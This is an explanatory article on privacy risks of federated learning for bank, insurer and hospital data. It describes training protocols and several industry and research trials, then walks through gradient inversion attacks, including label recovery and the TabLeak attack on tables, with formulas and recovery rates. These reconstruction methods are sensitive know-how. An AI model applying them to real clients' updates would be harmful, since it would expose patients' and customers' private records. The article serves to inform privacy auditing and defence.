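# Privacy risks of federated learning on financial, insurance and health records

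## What is federated learning, and why do banks, insurers and hospitals use it?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on records that several parties hold, without gathering those records in one place. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records, such as patient files or bank transactions, and sends an update to a coordinating server. The update is a long list of numbers computed from the records, and the records themselves stay with the client. The server merges the updates and returns an improved model.

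McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted models to learn from the photos and typed messages on people's phones without uploading either. Banks, insurers and hospitals adopted the method because each of them alone often has too few examples of what it wants to predict. A hospital may see only a handful of patients a year with a rare cancer. An insurer has many policyholders but few claims, and a bank sees only its own part of a fraud that runs through several banks.

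Pooling their records would help these institutions, but they usually cannot do it. In *Federated Machine Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) described the data of most industries as "isolated islands" and proposed federated learning as a way for organisations to share knowledge despite this separation and tightening privacy rules. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, similarly notes that the total number of patients may be large, but many separate health systems hold their records, and cost, privacy and regulation prevent them from being combined.

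McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that clients must still place some trust in the server, and Boutros counts privacy risk among federated learning's drawbacks. Promoters of the method nonetheless tend to treat the privacy problem as solved. The Hong Kong Applied Science and Technology Research Institute (ASTRI), working with the city's Insurance Authority, tells insurers in its *Whitepaper on Federated Learning* (2025) that they can combine data sources "without compromising data privacy". How much trust clients must place in the server depends on what an update contains, and therefore on how training works.

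### One training round

A model of this kind is a set of numbers, its weights, that turn a person's record into a prediction, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital. Training adjusts the weights in rounds:

1. The server sends the current weights to the clients taking part.
2. Each client runs the model on its own records, compares the predictions with what actually happened, and works out how to change the weights to reduce the error.
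3. Each client sends its update to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more records more heavily, and so arrives at the weights for the next round.

In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the simpler of the two protocols that McMahan and colleagues set out, each client computes a single gradient. A gradient has one number for every weight in the model, and that number measures how steeply the error would rise if the weight went up a little. Moving each weight a small step the other way therefore lowers the error. If client k holds nₖ of the n records overall, and its average gradient is gₖ, the server replaces the weights w with

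w − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

For example, two hospitals might train a model with a single weight, currently 1.0, and a learning rate of 0.5. Hospital A has 300 records and a gradient of 0.2, and Hospital B has 100 records and a gradient of −0.2. The average gradient, weighted by number of records, is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new weight is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The hospitals could instead take the step themselves and send the resulting weights, 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, whose weighted average is also 0.95. The two versions are the same for privacy, because whoever runs the server knows the old weight and the learning rate and can calculate A's gradient from its new weight as (1.0 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.2.

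FedAvg (federated averaging) builds on the version in which clients send weights. Each client splits its records into batches, takes a step on each batch in turn, and may go through all its records several times before reporting to the server. With batches of 50 and five passes, Hospital A would take 5 × 300 / 50 = 30 steps and send only its final weights. The server's operator can still compute the total change in the weights, but does not see the 30 gradients that produced it. McMahan and colleagues adopted this method to reduce communication, since phones have slow uploads, and any privacy benefit was a side effect. The extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. If a client treats all its records as one batch and makes one pass, FedAvg becomes FedSGD again.

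### Same columns or same people

The two hospitals in the example record the same things about different people. Yang and colleagues call this horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns for the same people. For example, an insurer knows a customer's policies and claims, and a clinic knows the same customer's cholesterol. Because neither has all the columns, they exchange intermediate results of the calculation, whereas horizontal clients exchange the model's weights or gradients.

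Vertical learning also requires the parties to find out which customers they share. In one of its trials, ASTRI had an insurer put customers' Hong Kong identity card numbers through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length scrambled string, so the parties could match the strings. Identity numbers follow a fixed pattern of letters and digits, so an attacker could run every possible number through the same function and look for matches. ASTRI recommends further safeguards.

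*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" training, which can involve up to ten billion phones and other devices. Cross-device training uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 5% or more of them are expected to drop out. In a consortium of hospitals, nearly all members are available nearly all the time.

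Training across hospitals rather than phones has both advantages and drawbacks for privacy. A hospital's update combines data from many patients, whereas a phone's update usually concerns one person. But a hospital takes part under its own name in many rounds, so the server's operator can collect a long series of updates computed from the same patients. A phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the system does not address it individually.

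### How a patient becomes a row of numbers

Banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and columns that mix categories with quantities. A model accepts only numbers, so each client has to convert its records to numbers. One invented example is the record of a 62-year-old woman who spent nine days in hospital with heart failure and was readmitted within a month.

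| Field | Value in the record | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | 0.8 |
| Days in hospital | 9 | 1.0 |
| Sex | female | 1, 0 |
| Diagnosis | heart failure | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Readmitted within 30 days (the outcome to predict) | yes | 1 |

For the continuous fields, age and length of stay, the client subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that the fields have a similar range. If the average age is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, an age of 62 becomes 0.8. The patient's length of stay becomes 1.0, assuming an average of five days and a standard deviation of four. For the categorical fields, sex and diagnosis, the client uses one-hot encoding, which creates a column for every possible category and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. The four diagnosis columns stand for asthma, diabetes, heart failure and stroke,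 in that order. The patient's record is now the eight numbers 0.8, 1.0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, plus the outcome.

Real tables get much wider than this. A diagnosis field with 1,000 possible codes becomes 1,000 columns, 999 of which are zero for any single diagnosis.

Anyone who knows the column layout and the scaling can recover the original values. A scaled age of 0.8, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, converts back to 0.8 × 15 + 50 = 62. In horizontal learning, all the clients know the layout because they must agree on the columns for averaging their weights to make sense. A client could keep its means and standard deviations private, which would make the patient's age harder to recover but would not hide her diagnosis.

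McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that when each of a model's inputs marks whether a certain word occurs, most inputs are zero, and the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. One-hot columns for diagnoses are sparse in the same way. McMahan and colleagues added that a gradient summed over many records in a denser model is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible.

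### Who could misuse an update

A member of the consortium, a software supplier, or a neutral body chosen by the members runs the server. The operator of an "honest-but-curious" server follows the protocol but also studies the updates to see what they reveal about the records, and nothing in the clients' logs would look wrong. The operator of a malicious server also alters the model sent to clients so that their updates reveal more than they normally would.

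*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a cryptographic protocol for combining updates. It makes the same distinction between "semi-honest" and malicious operators, and also considers malicious clients, who may conspire with one another or with the server.

A client working alone sees much less than the server, since it receives only the combined model, but this gives little protection in a small consortium. In the earlier example, Hospital B can calculate Hospital A's update if it knows that A has 300 records to its own 100. B receives the new weight, 0.95, and knows that its own contribution was 1.1, so A's update must be (0.95 − 0.25 × 1.1) / 0.75 = 0.9. With 13 members, the same arithmetic gives one member only the merged contribution of the other twelve, and eleven of them would have to share their updates with it to isolate the last.

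An intruder could also break into the server, even if the members of a consortium trust each other completely. An intruder who only reads can learn what a curious operator could, and one who can change the outgoing model can do what a malicious operator could. McMahan and colleagues argued that a server has no reason to keep updates after applying them. If the operator deletes them, an intruder will find nothing from past rounds except the model itself.

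### Pilots and working systems

Federated learning is in routine use on phones. According to Avent and colleagues, by 2019 Google was using it extensively in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for its own keyboard and for the classifier that recognises "Hey Siri". For financial, insurance and health records, the best-described cases are trials and research studies.

The largest by volume is a trial by Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions. Swift (2024) announced the experiment with ten banks, promising a "secure infrastructure" for the exchange. By September 2025 the group had grown to 13, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. Swift (2025) reported that they had trained a model on ten million transactions to spot anomalous payments, and that it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's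 data. The announcement gives no detection rates, so it is hard to tell what share of frauds either model caught. The transactions were artificial, so no customer's data was at risk, but the result may not carry over to real fraud. Swift said it would recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions.

Health researchers have gone further with real data, though on a smaller scale. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registry records to predict death within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. They converted both countries' records to the OMOP common data model, a shared format for health data, then trained a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per column. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died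 a higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The federated model scored 0.805 on Danish patients and 0.791 on Norwegian patients. A model trained only on Danish data scored 0.806 and 0.791, so Denmark gained nothing from federation on this measure. A model trained only on Norwegian data scored slightly higher than the federated model on Norwegian patients (0.802) but lower on Danish patients (0.784). The team's claim that federation improves generalisability rests more on a second measure, based on precision and recall. On that measure, the federated model's scores for the two countries were closer together than either local model's, though the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. The team names the lack of external validation and of clinical use as the study's key limitations. It also ran the system on a local network segment, which suggests this was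 more a test of the method than a live link between two national registries.

The atomCAT consortium has a stronger case for federated learning, because anal cancer is so rare that few centres could build a model alone. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, the consortium trained survival models on 1,428 real patients at 14 centres, about 100 per centre, and then checked them on 277 patients at two others. The models ranked patients' outcomes with a c-index (a relative of the AUC for survival data) between 0.68 and 0.79. This is also a research study. Each centre has few patients, which is the reason for federating, but it also means that each update is computed from few people's records.

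Some health studies that sound like multi-hospital deployments are simulations. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, by Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, predicts readmission within 30 days, but they tested their system on synthetic patients and by dividing up MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records. They describe deployment across several sites as still under way.

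In insurance, ASTRI ran three trials of vertical federated learning in Hong Kong. The one closest to health records was between an insurer, with 1,000 customers and three fields (age, gender and policy month), and a healthcare centre, with 403 people and 36 fields, including body fat, cholesterol and fasting blood glucose. The partners used the 312 people they had in common to train a model that predicts whether a customer had ever filed a claim. ASTRI reports performance two times better than with the insurance data alone. That figure deserves little weight because the model was validated on only about 62 customers, a fifth of the sample. ASTRI suggests comparing such a model with traditional statistics when the sample is so small. The records appear to be real, since the only data ASTRI identifies as synthetic is the credit data in another trial, on pet insurance renewals.

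The remaining trial matched 1,066 customers of a life insurer and a retailer to predict who would buy a policy. Among the trial's safeguards, ASTRI describes AES-256, a standard cipher, as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. AES-256 does not allow this, so it is unclear which protection the partners used during training.

Commercial systems may be further along than the published trials. ASTRI notes that PayPal has built a platform on which businesses can jointly train a fraud model. It also cites a 12% improvement in a model of small-business loan risk at WeBank, a Chinese bank that released one of the main federated learning toolkits. That figure comes from WeBank itself, and ASTRI does not say how many borrowers it covers or whether the model is now used to decide real loans.

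## How can a model update reveal the records behind it?

The privacy of records in federated learning depends on whether someone who holds a client's update can reconstruct the records from it. There are two main ways to try. The first is to divide one part of the update by another, which recovers a record exactly if nothing else is mixed in with it. The second is to guess the records, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust the guess to bring that gradient closer to the real one. An honest-but-curious server operator can try either method, because both start from the model the server sent out and the update it received.

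### One record and one division

Neural networks for tabular data commonly start with a fully connected layer, in which every unit, or neuron, receives every column of the record. The neuron multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and adds another number, its bias. For a record x, a neuron with weights w and bias b computes z = w · x + b. The ReLU function then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

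The gradient has one entry for each weight and one for the bias. The loss L, the model's error on the record, depends on this neuron's weights and bias only through z. Let c stand for the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. Raising the bias by a small amount raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is c. Raising a column's weight by a small amount raises z by that amount times the column's value, so the weight gradient is c times the record:

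∂L/∂b = c

∂L/∂w = c x

The attacker does not know c, which depends on the outcome and on all the later layers. But c appears in both gradients, so it cancels:

(∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b) = x

This works with a single neuron, provided z is positive and c is not zero. When z is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so both gradients are zero and reveal nothing about the record.

Suppose a table has columns for age (scaled as before), diabetes and asthma. A 56-year-old with diabetes but not asthma becomes the record (0.42, 1, 0). If the bias gradient is −0.3, the weight gradient is −0.3 times the record, or (−0.126, −0.3, 0). The server's operator can divide each number by −0.3 to recover the record.

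Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input to a fully connected layer can be recovered from the gradients, whatever the rest of the network looks like. For a layer deep inside the network, that input is a processed version of the record. If only fully connected layers come before it, the attacker can work back through them one by one to recover the record itself.

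### Two records in one gradient

A second patient in the batch is a 38-year-old with asthma, whose record is (−0.8, 0, 1). If her bias gradient at the same neuron is −0.1, her weight gradient is (0.08, 0, −0.1). A FedSGD client sends the average gradient of its batch, but the ratio of weight gradient to bias gradient is the same as for the sums, because averaging divides both by the same number. The weight gradients add up to (−0.046, −0.3, −0.1) and the bias gradients to −0.4. Division gives (0.115, 0.75, 0.25), which matches neither patient and would describe a 52-year-old with three quarters of a diabetes diagnosis and one quarter of an asthma diagnosis.

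In general, as Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, set out, the division returns a weighted sum of the records that activate the neuron:

ratio = Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ, where αⱼ = cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ

In the example, the weights α are 0.75 and 0.25. The result is recognizable as a blend because it has fractions in the one-hot columns, which can only hold 0 or 1 in a real record. If both patients had diabetes, however, the result would be (0.115, 1, 0), a plausible record of a 52-year-old diabetic who does not exist. Diana and colleagues point out that people can often see when a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but rarely when a row of numbers is.

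Blending the records in a batch does not protect all of them. A layer may have a thousand neurons, each responding to a different subset of the records. If a neuron responds only to the asthma patient's record, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the exact record. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), researchers extracted photographs this way from a network whose weights they had not altered. A malicious operator can also choose weights that isolate records.

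One exposed record can then expose others. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, subtract each recovered record's contribution from the gradient and look for records whose contributions are no longer mixed with others. In the example, the operator who has the asthma patient's record and outcome can run them through the model and compute her exact contribution. Subtracting (0.08, 0, −0.1) from the summed weight gradient and −0.1 from the summed bias gradient leaves (−0.126, −0.3, 0) and −0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives the diabetic patient's record.

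One attack used a single FedSGD gradient from an honestly trained network to recover 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, and every record in a tabular batch of 64. The attack requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU, which is more typical of models for tables than of models for images.

Other attacks try to separate all the blended records at once. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares neurons to microphones at a party, each recording the same voices at different volumes. It uses a standard method for separating voices to recover images from batches of up to 1,024. The attack also assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which does not carry over to tables because their columns have no such order.

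*SPEAR* (2024) instead uses the zeros that ReLU produces. About half of the c values are zero in an untrained network, and separating the records incorrectly would almost never reproduce that pattern. The attack recovers batches of up to about 25 records exactly, but its running time grows exponentially with batch size. It also needs the batch to have fewer records than the input has columns, which Diana and colleagues consider rare for tables.

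### Guessing until the gradients match

Networks for images rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so attackers who wanted photographs needed a different method. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced gradient matching, which works as follows:

1. The attacker fills a dummy record with random numbers.
2. The attacker runs it through the model that the client used and computes its gradient.
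3. The attacker measures the distance between this gradient and the one the client sent.
4. The attacker works out how a small change to each entry of the dummy record would alter that distance, adjusts the entries to reduce it, and returns to step 2.

Ordinary training holds the records fixed and adjusts the weights. Gradient matching holds the weights fixed and adjusts the records. If g(x, y) is the gradient that record x with label y produces, the attacker looks for

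x̂ = the x′ that minimises D(g(x, y), g(x′, y)) + λ R(x′)

Here the label is the outcome the model learns to predict, D measures distance, R penalizes implausible records and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Zhu and colleagues used the squared distance for D and no penalty. They recovered small photographs almost perfectly, and sentences with only a few wrong words. Their conditions were favourable, though, because the networks had random weights and, for the image experiments, the team replaced ReLU with a smoother function.

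Geiping and colleagues replaced the squared distance with a loss based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two gradients:

D = 1 − (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

The loss is 0 when the gradients point the same way, even if one is much longer. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the record, while its direction carries information about the record's contents. Gradients shrink as training goes on, and a method that depends on their length works less well.

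In a test on a trained network, the attack scored 20.1 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, where higher is better. When it used the squared distance instead, the score fell to 15.1. The attack also recovered recognisable, though imperfect, photographs from a trained network with 152 layers. It penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique with no direct equivalent for data in a table.

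### Why attackers recover the label first

The method of Zhu and colleagues, which guesses a record and its label together, got the label wrong in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on the image collection (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020, *iDLG*). With a wrong label, the search tries to match the gradient using the wrong outcome. Zhao and colleagues showed that, for models that choose between categories, the attacker can read the label from the gradient and then search for the record alone.

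Such a model gives each possible outcome a probability, and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For the output neuron of outcome k, the bias gradient is then

pₖ − 1 if k is the true outcome, and pₖ if it is not

Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, only the true outcome has a negative gradient. The heart failure patient from the first section was readmitted within a month. If the model gave her a 10% chance of readmission, the gradient is −0.9 for "readmitted" and 0.9 for "not readmitted", and the minus sign shows that she was readmitted. In health and finance, the label may be a death or a loan default, so revealing it is a breach even if the rest of the record stays hidden.

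The sign rule got every label right in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but it needs a separate gradient for each record. An attacker who has only the average gradient for a batch can still estimate how many records have each label. The average bias gradient for an outcome equals the average predicted probability minus the share of records with that outcome. For example, if a hospital's batch has 50 patients, with an average predicted chance of readmission of 0.2 and an average bias gradient of −0.1, the share readmitted is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 15 patients.

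The attacker cannot see the average prediction for the hospital's own patients, but an earlier method, described in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), approximates it by feeding random data to the model. The rule does not apply to models that predict an amount, such as the size of an insurance claim.

### Why larger batches make recovery harder

In a larger batch, more records activate each neuron, so the division can isolate fewer of them. With gradient matching, the attacker has to solve for more unknowns from a gradient of the same length. A record of eight numbers has eight unknowns, and a batch of 32 such records has 256. The order of the records also doesn't affect the average gradient, so N records can be arranged in N! ways that all fit equally well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their search slowed down on batches because it could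 move back and forth between these arrangements. They got better results by adjusting one record at a time.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived an upper limit on the error of gradient matching. One part of this limit grows with the square root of the batch size. The proof assumes that the attack's search has a single best answer and moves steadily towards it, which is generally untrue of neural networks, so the result is a rough guide. Guo and colleagues also explain that records are harder to tell apart when their gradients are similar, as happens when many of them share a label or the model is already well trained.

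The protection is also uneven. When Geiping and colleagues attacked a batch of 100 images, most of the results were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object. A batch's average score can therefore hide a few people whose records are badly exposed.

### Why several local steps make recovery harder

If a FedAvg client has a single record, the record can still be recovered when the client sends only the total change in its weights. At every step, the weight gradient of each first-layer neuron is a multiple of that record. With plain gradient steps, the total change is therefore also a multiple of it, and dividing that change by the change in the neuron's bias returns the record. Geiping and colleagues found something similar with gradient matching, where 100 local steps on a single photograph did not make their reconstruction worse.

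Local steps do make individual records harder to recover when there are many records. Over the 30 steps that Hospital A took in the first section's example, a neuron's total change combines contributions from every patient who activated it at any step, possibly all 300. Subtracting a recovered patient's contribution is also no longer exact, because that contribution depends on weights that the hospital never sent.

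Gradient matching runs into the same hidden weights. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, write the update after T steps, with learning rate η, as an average:

(w₀ − w_T) / (ηT) = (1/T) Σₜ gₜ

Each gradient gₜ comes from a different set of weights, and the operator knows only the first set, w₀, so it cannot test a guess on a single model. Dimitrov and colleagues add that the operator does not know which records were in which batch, and that the changing weights distort the estimates of the labels. They simulate the client's entire training run on dummy records and compare the final weights with the client's, which takes more computation with every extra step. Xia and colleagues avoid the simulation by computing the dummy records' gradients at two estimated sets of weights, but they assume the attacker already knows the labels.

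### From photographs to text and tables

Most of the early work after Zhu and colleagues concentrated on photographs. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) recovered images from batches of 8 to 48 by adding further assumptions about what natural images look like. Text needed other methods, because a search that makes small adjustments can end up between two vocabulary entries instead of on an actual word. Researchers have since built attacks for text, including *SOMP* (2026), which targets large language models, and *TIGER* (2026), which targets transformers, the type of network those models are based on.

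Tables combine continuous data, such as ages and incomes, with categorical data, such as diagnoses. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive attack designed for tables.

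## How does an attack designed for tables work, and how much does it recover?

Vero and colleagues designed TabLeak to address two obstacles that an attacker faces with tables but not with photographs. The attacker cannot adjust a category gradually, and cannot tell whether a reconstructed row is correct by looking at it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had already attacked tabular federated learning in *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, using a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate real data. According to Vero and colleagues, that attack lets a malicious client learn about the distribution of other clients' data but does not reconstruct individual records.

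### Why tables need their own attack

Gradient matching relies on small adjustments, but a one-hot field has no valid values between categories. Trying every possibility is impractical because eight categorical fields with ten categories each allow 100 million combinations for one person, and the attacker has to get a whole batch right at once.

The attack's accuracy also depends more on its random starting point when a table mixes categorical and continuous fields. Vero and colleagues found this in tests on six synthetic tables of ten fields each, ranging from all continuous to all categorical. They attacked the same batches of 32 records from 30 random starting points.

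Once the search is over, the attacker has trouble judging the result because nothing in a wrong row reveals the mistake. Getting 80% of a batch's fields right is much less useful than it sounds if the attacker does not know which 80%.

### Making categories adjustable

For each categorical field, TabLeak searches over a list of scores, one per category, which can be any numbers. The softmax function turns the scores z into positive shares that add up to 1:

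share of category j = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In the diagnosis field from the first section, which has columns for asthma, diabetes, heart failure and stroke, scores of 0, 0, 2 and 0 give heart failure a share of 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. If the attacker raises the third score to 5, heart failure gets 0.98 and the others less than 0.01 each. The attacker can move from one diagnosis to another in small steps, and the shares always add up to 1, as the values in a one-hot field do. When the search ends, the attacker picks the category with the largest share. Zhu and colleagues had used the same method to guess labels, and Vero and colleagues applied it to every categorical field.

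Continuous fields need less treatment. The attack keeps each one within a plausible range, which Vero and colleagues argue an attacker can usually guess from the column's name. The rest follows the earlier attack by Geiping and colleagues. The attacker estimates the labels, then adjusts the dummy batch 1,500 times to reduce the cosine loss.

### Combining 30 attempts

TabLeak runs this search 30 times from different random starting points, and each attempt produces its own version of the batch. The attacker cannot simply average these versions, because the heart failure patient may be row 1 in one and row 7 in another.

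The attacker therefore uses the attempt whose gradient was closest to the client's as a reference. For every other attempt, the attacker counts how many fields match between each of its rows and each row of the reference, treating close numbers as equal. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items from two lists, finds the pairing of rows with the most matches in total. The attacker then takes the median of the 30 values for each entry of each row.

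For example, suppose an attacker makes only four attempts and has already lined up the rows. The table shows the diagnosis shares from each attempt for the same patient.

| | Asthma | Diabetes | Heart failure | Stroke | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | heart failure |
| Attempt 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | heart failure |
| Attempt 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | diabetes |
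| Attempt 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | heart failure |
| Median | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.65 | 0.10 | heart failure |

With four values, the median is the average of the middle two. The third attempt went wrong, but the pooled answer is still heart failure.

The disagreement is also useful, because it shows the attacker how far to trust the answer. TabLeak measures it with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. If a field has M categories and a share pₘ of the attempts chose category m, then

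entropy = −Σₘ pₘ log pₘ / log M

The result is 0 when all attempts agree and 1 when they split evenly over all the categories. In the example, three quarters of the attempts chose heart failure and one quarter chose diabetes, so the result is 0.56 / 1.39 = 0.41. For a continuous field, TabLeak uses the entropy of a bell curve, ½ + ½ log(2πσ²), where σ² is the variance of the attempts' values. This entropy rises with the variance, so it ranks continuous fields by how much the attempts differ. The attacker can compute all of this without any of the true records.

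More attempts improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. In one test on batches of 32, it rose from 71.8% with one attempt to 75.1% with five and 77.4% with 30. Vero and colleagues ran each experiment on a single processor core, so the attack does not need special hardware.

### How Vero and colleagues tested it

The experiments used four public datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Adult covers 45,222 people from a US census, with 14 fields such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. German Credit has records on 1,000 loan applicants, and Lawschool Admissions has records on 96,584 law students. Health Heritage, with 218,415 records, comes from a contest to predict hospital stays from insurance claims.

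The simulated client used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and sent a single FedSGD gradient before any training, which favours the attacker. Each figure is an average over 50 random batches.

A reconstructed row's accuracy is the fraction of its fields that are correct. A categorical field must match exactly, and a continuous field must fall within 0.319 standard deviations of the true value, which on Adult means 4.2 years of age, 3.8 weekly hours or $2,395 of capital gain. The tolerance is somewhat arbitrary, but Vero and colleagues fixed it before running any experiments. They also measured the typical size of the errors in the continuous fields, and TabLeak again had smaller errors than the earlier attack at large batch sizes.

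The paper compares the attacks with random guessing to show how much of their accuracy could be luck. The guesses ignore the gradient and fill in each field at random, according to how common each value is in the dataset. An attack that scores no better has extracted no information from the update. Guessing scores higher on larger batches, rising on the Adult dataset from 43.3% for one record to 61.2% for 128. This is because the scoring ignores the order of the records, so a longer list of guesses is more likely to include one that resembles each real person.

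### How much it recovered

The table gives the percentage of fields recovered on Adult. The attacker already knows the labels in the first and third columns of results, but has to estimate them from the gradient in the second.

| Batch size | TabLeak, known labels | TabLeak, estimated labels | Geiping and colleagues, known labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 53.9 |
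| 16 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| 32 | 79.3 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| 64 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| 128 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |

Each person's record has 14 fields, so TabLeak's 79.3% accuracy at a batch size of 32 means it gets about 11 fields right, compared with about nine for the earlier attack and eight for guessing. At a batch size of 128, TabLeak gets ten right and guessing gets between eight and nine, while the earlier attack does slightly worse than guessing. An auditor who had tested such a system only with the earlier attack would have wrongly concluded that batches of 128 leak nothing.

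Both attacks recover more than 90% of the fields in a batch of eight, so an attacker hardly needs a method designed for tables when batches are small. Knowing the labels also matters most for small batches. Estimating them lowers TabLeak's recovery rate by 8.5 points at a batch size of eight but has no effect at 128.

Both additions improve accuracy. At a batch size of 32, accuracy falls from 79.3% to 74.3% without pooling and to 70.8% without the softmax step. More rounds of adjustment can raise accuracy further. In a separate run, increasing them from 1,500 to 10,000 raised accuracy from 78.8% to 83.7%.

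The other datasets show the same pattern. Again, the table gives the percentage of fields recovered when the attacker knows the labels.

| Dataset | Categorical and continuous fields | TabLeak, batch of 32 | Guessing, batch of 32 | TabLeak, batch of 128 | Guessing, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 and 6 | 79.3 | 58.0 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| German Credit | 13 and 7 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 72.3 | 61.0 |
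| Lawschool Admissions | 5 and 2 | 84.9 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 63.4 |
| Health Heritage | 6 and 11 | 70.8 | 43.4 | 63.5 | 46.8 |

TabLeak is least accurate on Health Heritage, but that doesn't make the dataset the safest. Its values are also the hardest to guess, and at a batch size of 128 TabLeak beats guessing by 16.7 points there, more than on any other dataset. Part of the difference in accuracy between datasets therefore comes from how predictable people's data are, rather than from the attack.

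Hospital and bank tables are often much wider than these. Vero and colleagues also attacked a synthetic table with 250 fields, which one-hot encoding turned into 1,231 columns. At a batch size of 32, TabLeak recovered 55.0% of the fields, against 20.1% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower than on Adult, but it beat guessing by 35 percentage points instead of 21. However, real fields are usually easier to predict than synthetic ones.

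### What the accuracy figure counts

Someone without the gradient could do better than guess at random. If 90% of people share a value, random draws match a single person's value 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while always answering with the common value is right 90% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, uses this kind of constant answer as its baseline. Vero and colleagues do not report one. A constant answer might not beat random draws on a large batch, where varied guesses are more likely to resemble someone, but without the comparison it is unclear how much of TabLeak's lead would remain.

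Adult also records education twice, as a category and as a number, and *SoK* found that the number is a one-to-one recoding of the category. An attack that recovers a person's education can therefore get credit for two of the 14 fields. Another field, fnlwgt, is a statistical weight that the census assigned to each record, and recovering it would not expose sensitive personal information.

An average also does not show how many people's records the attacker recovers in full. If each of the 14 fields in Adult had an independent 79.3% chance of being right, all 14 would be right for only about 4% of people. The share would be about half at 95.2%, the accuracy for batches of eight, and about 1% at 71.4%. Errors probably cluster in some records, so the true shares may well be higher, but Vero and colleagues do not report them.

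*Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning* (Osterberg Nilsson, Birr Engvall and colleagues, 2026) measured the exact match rate, the share of records that an attack recovers completely. It found that average accuracy can overstate complete recovery when the data is sparse. In a table with hundreds of rarely used columns, an attack can reach high average accuracy by getting the zeros right. A partly recovered record can still harm a patient if the correct fields include a diagnosis and enough detail to identify them.

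### Are the confident fields just the common ones?

An attacker can estimate which recovered fields are likely to be right without seeing the true data. Vero and colleagues ranked the fields in a batch by entropy, which measures how much the 30 attempts disagreed, with separate rankings for categorical and continuous fields. For Adult batches of 128, 94.3% of categorical fields and 93.5% of continuous fields were right in the quarter with the most agreement, compared with 62.8% and 42.2% in the quarter with the most disagreement. Vero and colleagues therefore conclude that a low average accuracy gives a false sense of privacy.

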